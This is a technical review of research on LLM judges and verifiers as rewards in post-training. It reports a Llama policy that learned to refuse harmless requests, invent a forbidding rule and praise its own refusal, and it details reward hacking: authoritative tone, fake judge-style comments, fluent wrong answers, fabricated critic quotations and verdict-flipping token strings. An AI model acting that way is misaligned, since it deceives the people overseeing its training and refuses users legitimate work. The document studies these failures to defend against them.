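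reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a user asks about chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for advising the user to call an ambulance and 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted. It also has an undesirable criterion, recommending a prescription drug, and an answer earns 2 points for avoiding it. An answer that advises calling an ambulance, asks no questions and recommends no drug scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

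The remaining option is to have the judge compare the policy's answers with one another and to reward each answer in proportion to the number of comparisons it wins. If four answers win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, their GRPO advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

### Probabilities against wins

*RRC* tested how much the conversion matters. It trained discriminative and generative reward models on the same 40,500 human preferences, although only the generative ones also learned from the annotators' written explanations. The generative model was clearly better at ranking pairs of answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of that advantage disappeared when the probability of its verdict was used as the reward for training a policy.

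They then replaced the probabilities with wins. In one version, the judge compares the policy's eight answers to a prompt with each other. In the other, it compares each answer with eight "anchors", which are answers that a fixed model wrote before training. The judge can also vote several times on each comparison. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with reward models of the same size. AlpacaEval2 measures how often an LLM judge prefers the policy's answer to one from GPT-4.

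| Reward | Judgements per prompt | Training time | AlpacaEval2 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative score | 8 scores | 8.2 hours | 33.2% | 42.0% |
| Verdict probability | 8 | 10.5 hours | 35.8% | 41.2% |
| Wins against the other answers | 28 | 13.2 hours | 38.7% | 46.4% |
| Wins against anchors | 64 | 10.6 hours | 39.4% | 47.8% |
| Wins against the other answers, 8 votes | 224 | 15.2 hours | 40.0% | 47.4% |
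| Wins against anchors, 8 votes | 512 | 11.8 hours | 41.3% | 48.6% |

The best result, 41.3%, is 5.5 points above the result for verdict probabilities. Counting wins adds 3.6 of those points, and repeating the votes adds the other 1.9. The improvement on MATH is reassuring because a maths score doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

Extra judgements alone don't explain the gain. With smaller 3-billion-parameter reward models, the researchers gave the probability method as many queries as the win method. On AlpacaEval2, averaging the probabilities gave 30.1% and taking majority votes gave 32.8%. Counting wins gave 36.4% when the policy's answers were compared with each other and 35.8% when they were compared with anchors.

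The query counts are harder to reconcile with the paper's claims about efficiency. Comparing all pairs of m answers takes m(m − 1)/2 judgements, which grows with the square of m, although the paper labels it as m log m. Comparing each answer with a set of anchors takes fewer judgements only if there are fewer than (m − 1)/2 anchors, which means at most three for a group of eight answers. With eight anchors, the same group needs more than twice as many judgements as comparing all pairs. Anchors still took less time, which the paper attributes to preparing them in advance, but the judge must make every comparison during training. The time saved may instead come from differences in how the system batched the queries.

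The paper argues that wins also capture how much better one answer is than another, but this isn't quite right when answers are compared only with each other. If the judge's comparisons are consistent, eight answers always get 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, whether they are nearly identical or very different. GRPO then gives the top answer an advantage of +1.53 in every group, even where the ranking is mostly noise. Comparing answers with anchors avoids this, since two similar answers will usually beat the same anchors and get the same reward.

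### More accurate judges, worse writers

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that give a direct verdict with judges that reason first, and used both to train policies to write stories. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs of human-written stories from Reddit to predict which story in each pair had more reader votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. This model, the gold evaluator, was the standard of quality for the rest of the study. The researchers used it to relabel about 22,000 pairs, then trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those pairs.

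On a fixed set of story pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the direct judges did at every size. The researchers then used each judge for online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better one in each pair. To reduce the effect of order, they showed the judge each pair in both orders and dropped pairs from training when its verdicts cancelled out.

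The gold evaluator then compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. With a policy and judge of 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained by the direct judge peaked at 961 and the one trained by the reasoning judge at 803. At those peaks, the evaluator should prefer the story from the direct judge's policy about 71% of the time.

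A separate set of ratings covers all eight combinations of policy and judge size:

| Policy | Judge | Lead of direct verdicts at the peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
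| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Direct verdicts led in seven of the eight, and in five of those the interval excludes zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the stored comparisons. Each combination had one training run, so it is unknown how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

Policies trained by reasoning judges also declined further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for policies trained by the other judges. In the 4-billion-parameter case, the reasoning judge's rating of the policy kept rising while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Even among reasoning judges, accuracy did not reliably predict how well a judge worked as a source of reward. One judge worked better partway through its training, at 79.2% accuracy, than it did later at 82.3%.

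Raychev and colleagues explain that accuracy can mislead because it counts all mistakes equally, on a fixed set of pairs. In training, some mistakes move the policy much more than others, and the pairs come from a policy that keeps changing. Two equally accurate judges can therefore push a policy in quite different directions.

The experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the worse results. The direct judges learned by imitating the gold evaluator's labels, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, so the two groups also differ in how they were trained. The gold evaluator is itself a direct-verdict model from the same family as the judges, and it may share the direct judges' preferences. No people judged the stories, but when the researchers asked another model, Qwen3-235B, to compare the best stories from each group, it chose the direct-judge story in 42 of 80 cases, close to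 an even split.

A high rating also didn't guarantee variety. When both models had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy had the same opening line.

### Wrong conversion or wrong measure?

The two papers explain differently why accurate generative judges disappoint in training. *RRC* attributes the problem to the conversion of verdicts into scores, while Raychev and colleagues argue that accuracy on fixed data doesn't measure how useful a judge will be as a reward.

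Poor conversion of verdicts into rewards can't explain the result with stories, because online DPO uses only the judge's choice of the better story and doesn't require a score. Training with the more accurate judges still usually produced worse policies. Conversion does matter, though, since *RRC* got better policies from the same kind of judge by changing only how its verdicts became rewards. A developer who fixes the conversion still has to test the judge in training.

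A third study seems to reverse the result found with stories. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Yixin Liu, Yue Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 judges to predict its grades from 0 to 9, some directly and some after reasoning, then used these judges to train policies on general instructions with GRPO. Policies trained with direct judges earned nearly perfect rewards, but their grades from the gold judge eventually fell. Larger direct judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving by the gold judge's standard.

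Agreement with the gold judge on fixed data again did not predict which judge would train the better policy. A direct judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge slightly more than a reasoning judge with 4 billion did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but the policy trained with the reasoning judge received higher grades from the gold judge.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the Llama policy trained by the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. This made it much worse than the policy training began with, but the gold judge still gave its answers high grades, even after several changes to the judge's instructions meant to prevent this. GPT-4.1, the judge for a widely used benchmark called Arena-Hard, also graded them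 highly. The policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing section, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

In both studies, the winning judges were the same kind as the gold evaluator, direct in one study and reasoning in the other. The judges and evaluators may agree partly because they share blind spots, and the Llama policy shows how misleading such agreement can be. Neither study can show which kind of judge trains policies that people would prefer.

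A reasoning judge's training also affects how easily policies can exploit it. Yixin Liu and colleagues first taught theirs to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. When they skipped that step and used reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, policies exploited the reasoning judges much as they had exploited the direct ones. Hacking was also worse with judges that wrote about 43 tokens than with those that wrote about 200, and the policies trained with judges that wrote nearly 1,000 got the best grades from the gold judge. Running reasoning judges takes a lot of compute. The researchers gave them as many GPUs as the policy's training, and pairwise judging made training about six times slower.

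### Fluent wrong answers

Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K maths problems. The experiment needed no gold evaluator because a program could check the policy's answers. The only reward came from an LLM judge that read the problem and the solution, without a reference answer, and gave a direct verdict on whether the final answer was correct. The judges had no special training for this task.

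The table shows how often the judge accepted the policy's answers to 200 new problems, and how many of the answers were actually correct, before training and after 150 steps. The last column considers only the wrong answers that the judge would initially have rejected, and gives the share that it no longer rejected late in training.

| Policy | Judge | Accepted | Correct | Judge fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
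| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 98% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 82% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 37% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 97% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 65% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 41% |

The judges accepted more and more answers, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. The last column comes from this formula, where FP is the fraction of wrong answers that the judge accepts:

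fooled = (FP late in training − FP at the start) / (1 − FP at the start)

For the 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, training raised FP from 0.265 to about 0.86, roughly four-fifths of the way to its maximum of 1.

The same training method improved the larger policy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) when the reward was based on the true answers, so the method was strong enough to improve that policy. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with this reward, so its results are weaker evidence about the judge.

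Judges that had ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably before training tended to be fooled less. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, including Llama and OLMo judges, this reliability had a correlation of −0.69 with the fooled share. Larger judges did better within each family, but at 7 to 8 billion parameters the fooled share with the smaller policy still ranged from 37% for Qwen to 85% for OLMo. Being more capable than the policy did not guarantee that a judge would resist being fooled. In one planned comparison, the judge in the combination with the larger ability gap was fooled 3.5 times sooner.

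The policies wrote ordinary solutions with mistakes in them, not special phrases that trigger a high score. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the policy added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave the solution a score of 0.82.

These judges all gave direct verdicts, so a direct verdict doesn't by itself protect a judge from exploitation. xVerify did resist worthless answers, but it had a reference answer, and 31 is easy to reject when the reference is 41. Reasoning doesn't protect a judge either. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge reasoned through each maths solution, and the policy still learned to fool it.

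### When the policy learns the rubric

A rubric breaks a vague question about quality into smaller ones that should be easier to judge. A policy can still exploit the judge's mistakes in applying the criteria and whatever the criteria leave out.

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, separated the two. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b applying the rubric. Three leading models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. For each stretch of training, the researchers counted how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were judged unmet by all three models.

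With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both judges made the same types of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, counted a point as made when the answer never stated it, or accepted a statement on the right topic in place of the specific claim.

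Applying the rubric correctly still didn't produce better answers overall. The three models preferred the medical policy trained by gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

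The likely cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to avoiding faults or getting claims right. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they didn't test this explanation by training on a rubric with more penalties.

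A judge's smaller biases can do similar damage. Xuekang Wang, Zhuoyuan Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases by adding a bonus for a feature such as self-praise, certain words or a particular layout. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner if the rewarded feature often appeared in good answers, since training was already making that feature more common. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bias for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

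### What developers use

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes rubric scoring by an LLM judge as a standard way to train on tasks without checkable answers. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, cheap judges are still commonly used for this, partly because strong ones are expensive to run. Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge for evaluation, which cost 20 times as much per token as the one they used in training.

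DeepSeek has also moved from the scalar preference model of DeepSeek-R1 to the criteria-based judge of DeepSeek-V4. The policy acts as the judge in V4, so the judge is as capable as the model it grades. This should reduce mistakes in applying the criteria, but it doesn't help with faults that the criteria don't mention.

### Changing the rubric

If a policy exploits a rubric because the criteria never change, varying them might help. Rubric Dropout ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, and scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

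Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then tested the models on questions from other collections, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 grading the answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half of the rubric criteria during training raised the average grade late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to around 30% on medical ones. Dropping between 30% and 50% of the criteria worked best.

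Dropout mostly slows the decline. On science, the ordinary policy fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, and the policy with 50% dropout fell 16.4. Their peaks were close, at 67.5% and 69.8%, so dropout would help much less if a developer could stop training at the peak.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria both reward clear organisation and the program drops each independently with 50% probability, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that to 50% and improved the grades further. Neither version can add a penalty that the rubric lacks, so dropout addresses only part of the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

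Developers can also test a rubric before training on it. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers designed to exploit rubrics from 11 automatic generators, and it succeeded in 8% to 26% of 150 test cases. The exact rates deserve little weight, because the rate for one generator's rubrics ranged from 33.3% to 75.6% depending only on how the researchers verified the exploits. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates the policy's hacking and also repairs the rubric before training begins.

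A developer who can't prevent reward hacking may still be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues' check, which needs no other judge, compares how probable the policy's answers are with and without the rubric in its instructions. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write the way the rubric specifies. When the weak judge supplied the reward, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the three stronger models' grades peaked, while the training reward showed no sign of a problem.

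### Adding a critic

In debate, the judge also reads an argument against each answer. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model in two roles: a generator that solves a maths problem and a critic that argues the solution is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. Each role's reward is its share of the votes, so if six favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The researchers use reference answers only to measure accuracy, not to judge or train.

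Without a critic, the policy soon learned to fool the judge. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments made to look like the judge's own. About 90% of answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as it had been at the start. Debate raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% without a critic to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by a policy rewarded with the true answers. The greater benefit is that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. This matters most on tasks without reference answers, where a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

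The critic can also hack the judge. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic made up quotations from the solution and the judge accepted them. Letting the generator reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

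Debate also needed more training steps to reach its peak, at a quarter of the usual learning rate and with only half of each batch spent on solving problems. It is unclear whether it would work for essays or advice. A critic can point to a wrong sum in maths but can offer only an opinion on a story, and the judge may reward the more persuasive opinion.

Kenton and colleagues tried a simpler alternative, in which the judge saw two solutions at once and said which was better. The policy hacked the judge faster this way than when the judge saw one solution at a time. This limits what to expect from *RRC*'s rewards. Wins give the policy a clearer signal than probabilities do, but they come from the same judge, and *RRC* selected the best checkpoint from each run instead of measuring what happened after performance peaked.

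### Retraining the judge

A developer can also train the judge on the answers that fooled it. Haosen Wang describes AdvJudge-Zero, which found short strings of tokens that reverse a judge's verdict. A judge trained to resist such strings no longer accepted sudden bursts of wrong answers when it supplied the reward for training a policy on GSM8K and MATH.

Hardening a judge against odd strings may not help with fluent mistakes like the wrong sum of 31, because such answers look normal. The judge has to become better at finding errors, and further training doesn't always achieve that. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning made a verifier more accurate on fixed answers but also easier to exploit.

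A policy that keeps learning can also exploit new weaknesses in a judge that has stopped learning. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn alongside the policy gave results no better than having no critic.

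## Can one verifier serve both training and test time?

A single model can solve problems, judge solutions during training and choose among them at test time. This saves the memory and training that a separate verifier needs, and lets the verifier improve along with the policy. But a model that makes a mistake when writing a solution may also miss it when checking the solution. A policy trained on a verifier's rewards may also learn to make the mistakes that the verifier misses.

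### Filtering solutions for fine-tuning

Rejection sampling falls between reinforcement learning and best-of-N. The policy writes several solutions to each training problem, the verifier discards the bad ones, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the rest. DeepSeek built the 600,000 reasoning examples for DeepSeek-R1 this way. Expert iteration repeats the cycle, using the improved policy to write the next batch of solutions.

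The quality of the filtered set depends on the verifier's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures the benefit as follows:

verifier gain = precision − the policy's accuracy

Suppose the policy solves half the problems, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier accepts 45 correct and 15 wrong ones, so its precision is 75%, a gain of 25 points over the policy's 50%. The paper evaluated this measure at test time, with policies that tried again until the verifier accepted an answer. Across 144 pairs of policy and verifier, the measure predicted the real improvement well when the policy had up to ten attempts.

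A second round of filtering may raise precision a lot or not at all. If the verifier's mistakes are random, it will again catch 70% of the wrong solutions, and precision will rise to 90%. If it always accepts the same kinds of wrong solution, only those kinds remain after the first round, and precision stays at 75%.

Filtering usually puts less optimisation pressure on the verifier than reinforcement learning does, but more than a single selection. In the earlier example, 0.1% of the policy's answers were exploits that the scorer rated slightly above correct answers. A filter that keeps everything above 0.5 raises that share to 0.2%, and further rounds don't change it because exploits and correct answers all pass. If the developer instead keeps only the highest-scoring of every eight answers, and fine-tuning reproduces the mix of surviving answers exactly, two rounds are equivalent to best-of-64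 and three to best-of-512. Exploits then make up 0.8% of answers after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. A developer who stops after one or two rounds avoids most of this increase, whereas reinforcement learning can run for thousands of steps.

Developers don't always filter training data for correctness. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned *QED-Nano*, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes proofs, on 7,500 proofs from the much larger DeepSeekMath-V2. They kept the incorrect proofs because these might still teach the model something about proof writing.

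### The scorer that GRPO leaves out

PPO's value function, the network it trains to predict rewards, could serve as a verifier. It makes a new prediction after every token. If the policy solves the kennel problem one time in five, the value should start near 0.2 and fall towards 0 after a step that multiplies the wrong numbers. By the end of the solution, the value estimates whether the answer is correct. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to predict correctness at every token, so it learned almost the same thing.

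GRPO and similar methods drop the value network, so at the end of training the developer has a policy but nothing that can score its answers without a reference answer.

Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, trained a small Qwen model with PPO and used the value function to rank its solutions to MATH problems. Averaging the values over the whole solution worked better than using only the last value. The value function worked as a verifier, but less well than RL^V, the method they proposed.

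### Training the policy to verify

RL^V uses data that reinforcement learning already produces. During training, the policy writes many solutions, and a program labels each one correct or incorrect. RL^V also trains the policy to judge these solutions with a direct "Yes" or "No", as in GenRM, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. A weight, λ, sets how much this verification training counts relative to the reinforcement learning. At test time, the same model writes the solutions and scores them.

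Sareen and colleagues mostly used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on MATH. With 512 solutions per problem and weighted voting, RL^V was 4% more accurate on the MATH test problems than the same training without verification. It needed up to 32 times less compute to reach the same accuracy. On physics questions from GPQA, which are unlike the training problems, it led by more than 10%.

The baseline was weak, though. It was the ordinary policy, which was asked the same yes-or-no question without being trained to answer it, and its verdicts were right only about half the time, roughly what guessing would give. A separate verifier trained on the solutions from the same run is a fairer comparison, and its accuracy was similar to RL^V's. Sharing one model therefore removed the need for a second without making the verdicts noticeably worse.

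Whether it harmed solving depended on the algorithm. With GRPO, increasing λ raised the accuracy of verdicts from about 50% to 80% but lowered the accuracy of single solutions from about 54% to 35%. With a method that compares each answer's reward with the average of the others, verdicts improved as much, and solving was best with λ around 1. Adding a scalar head to the policy instead of asking it for "Yes" or "No" gave worse verdicts and solutions.

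Sareen and colleagues also used the scores to decide how long the model's solutions could be. The limit started at 1,024 tokens and rose to 2,048 and then 4,096 only if the winning answer's score was below a threshold. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose steadily with average solution length.

The verifier also worked on a policy it had not trained with. When it scored solutions from the original Qwen model, weighted voting was 5% more accurate than majority voting. With many samples, the original model came close to the trained policy's accuracy, although its single solutions were right only 34.1% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the trained policy.

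In RL^V, the reward always comes from the answer-matching program, so training never rewards the policy for producing wrong solutions that it would itself judge correct. This makes RL^V a safer form of sharing than using one verifier as both the reward and the selector.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Proofs have no final answer to match, so Shao and colleagues used a learned verifier in both roles. They built DeepSeekMath-V2 in stages.

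The team had a DeepSeek model write proofs for 17,503 contest problems. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The team used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to list a proof's faults and grade it. If the verifier's output followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the mathematicians' grade.

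Like other rewards based only on the verdict, this one gives full credit for a correct grade even if the verifier invents the flaws it cites. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's criticisms too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy. Because the same model helped set the reward and measured the improvement, some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier overrates.

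The verifier then supplied the reward for a policy that writes proofs. When the researchers asked this policy to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward to encourage honest assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × assessment score

The assessment score is high if the policy's grade for its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts the policy's reasons for that grade. A wrong proof that the policy grades as perfect earns 0, while a wrong proof whose faults it describes accurately earns 0.24. A correct proof that the policy also judges correctly earns 1, so the policy does best by finding and fixing faults before it answers.

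The team retrained the verifier on the policy's new proofs, which the verifier and meta-verifier labelled. For each proof, the verifier wrote many analyses, and the meta-verifier checked those that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof got that grade. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof got a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. This procedure works because repeated checks can catch an error that most single checks miss. If each check has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 checks will find it 99.9% of the time, but extra checks don't help if the verifier cannot recognise the flaw at all.

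The policy and the verifier shared weights throughout. In each round, the policy started from the newly trained verifier. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined both skills through rejection sampling and fine-tuning.

At test time, the final model wrote, checked and revised the proofs. It began by writing 64 proofs of a problem and checking each one 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of the checks of that proof, preferring checks that reported faults, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. This continued for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

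Mathematicians graded the results, so the scores don't depend on the verifier. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a US undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proof.

### Later proof systems

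Systems from 2026 kept much of this design but changed how much the training and test-time roles have in common. Qu and colleagues separated the two roles in QED-Nano. Its reward came from gpt-oss-20b, a fixed model that graded each proof from 0 to 7 against a marking scheme written by Gemini 3 Pro. The marking scheme makes grading easier, and using a small grader keeps training fast. QED-Nano scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 57% when it could use up to 2 million tokens per problem.

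*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also used a second layer of checking but assigned it to a different model. gpt-oss-120b graded each analysis that Intern-S2-Preview-35B wrote while learning to verify proofs through GRPO. A verdict in the wrong direction earned 0, and one in the right direction earned between 0.5 and 1. A separate model is less likely to share the verifier's errors, but it doesn't improve along with the verifier.

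In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general model, one fine-tuned on proofs and analyses from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and one trained by reinforcement learning. The reward for the third largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2 but omitted the self-assessment part. Together, the three models wrote, checked and revised proofs, and scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold threshold.

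In DeepSeek-V4, by contrast, the policy acts as its own judge. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a technical summary, DeepSeek trained solving and judging jointly, hoping that the two skills would improve together.

### Does learning to judge improve solving?

Two studies from 2026 tested that hope on maths problems with known answers. In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first to judge solutions and then to solve problems. For each problem, they collected 16 solutions, half from this model and half from another, and kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. The model read a solution, wrote an analysis and gave a verdict, and received a reward if the verdict was right. After 145 steps of this, they gave it 105 steps of ordinary training on solving problems. They trained a comparison model on solving for all 250 steps.

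| Training | Maths accuracy | Tokens per maths answer | Accuracy in other areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 22,600 | 74.5% |
| Solving only | 76.1% | 23,400 | 73.7% |
| Judging only | 75.9% | 22,400 | 77.8% |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8% | 14,800 | 78.1% |
| Both mixed, then solving | 79.7% | 16,400 | 75.0% |

Training a model to judge before training it to solve gave better and much shorter solutions than training it only to solve. Duo and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to drop bad lines of reasoning early, and words that signal backtracking, such as "but" and "wait", did become rarer. The order of training hardly affected accuracy in maths, where mixing the two tasks did equally well, but it mattered more in other areas, such as coding and following instructions.

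In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Yuxin Chen, Yu Wang and colleagues (2026) had smaller Qwen2.5 models judge only their own solutions. The models wrote new solutions throughout training, a program labelled them correct or incorrect, and the researchers again balanced the two groups. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six maths benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
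|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Judging only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Judging, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating phases | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

In both studies, training only on judging improved solving about as much as training on solving did. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained to judge also used about a quarter as many tokens per problem. However, training on judging before solving was slightly worse at that size than training on solving alone, so Duo and colleagues' larger gain from this order may depend on the model or on the solutions it judged. Alternating between the two tasks was the more reliable way to combine them.

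Learning to judge solutions plausibly helps a model solve problems, since checking a maths solution often means working through the problem. But Duo and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning improved models even when the rewards were spurious. A control run that rewarded random verdicts would show how much of the gain comes from learning to judge.

Training on solving problems improved judging less consistently. Yuxin Chen and colleagues had the models judge solutions from a DeepSeek model. Training on solving left the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at about 46%, while training on judging raised it to 62.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on solving raised accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, and training on judging raised it to 69.5%. The paper's conclusion that better solving doesn't bring better judging holds for the smaller models but not clearly for the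 largest.

The smallest model also served in both roles at test time, with 32 solutions per problem. When the model had been trained on judging, adding its verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy on MATH from 55.2% to 56.4%. When it had been trained on solving, adding its verdicts lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0%. A policy needs some training as a verifier before its verdicts on its own solutions are useful.

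### Shared blind spots

Even a trained model may have trouble detecting its own mistakes. If the policy is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, then 87% of the solutions it accepts are correct. If it accepts 40% of the wrong ones because they resemble its own reasoning, this precision falls to 77%.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* found across nine benchmarks that a model accepted another model's wrong answers more often when their solutions were more alike. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Training Qwen models to reason made them worse at filtering their own solutions and better at filtering those of other families.

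*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six verifiers on questions about medical images and found that all of them accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models. This held after accounting for verifiers that accept too many wrong answers from every model and for models whose wrong answers would fool any verifier.

Results for stronger models are less clear. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors when checking its own maths solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so errors in them may have been hard for any verifier to find. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models, could not find errors in the stronger models' work. A verifier from another family is therefore an improvement only if it is capable enough.

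### Selecting with the verifier that gave the reward

Training a policy on a verifier's rewards makes the verifier less useful for selecting among that policy's answers, even if the two share no weights. The policy stops making the errors that the verifier catches, so the wrong answers that remain are the ones it can't detect. Haosen Wang's judges accepted more wrong answers as training went on, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues' process scorer no longer beat majority voting.

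Retraining the verifier, as Shao and colleagues did, should slow this down. Another option is to add judges that make different mistakes. Moshkov and colleagues tested this on 300 proofs from their system. A jury of three outside models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) decided which proofs were correct. Each Nemotron version judged every proof eight times.

| Judges | Votes needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
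|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
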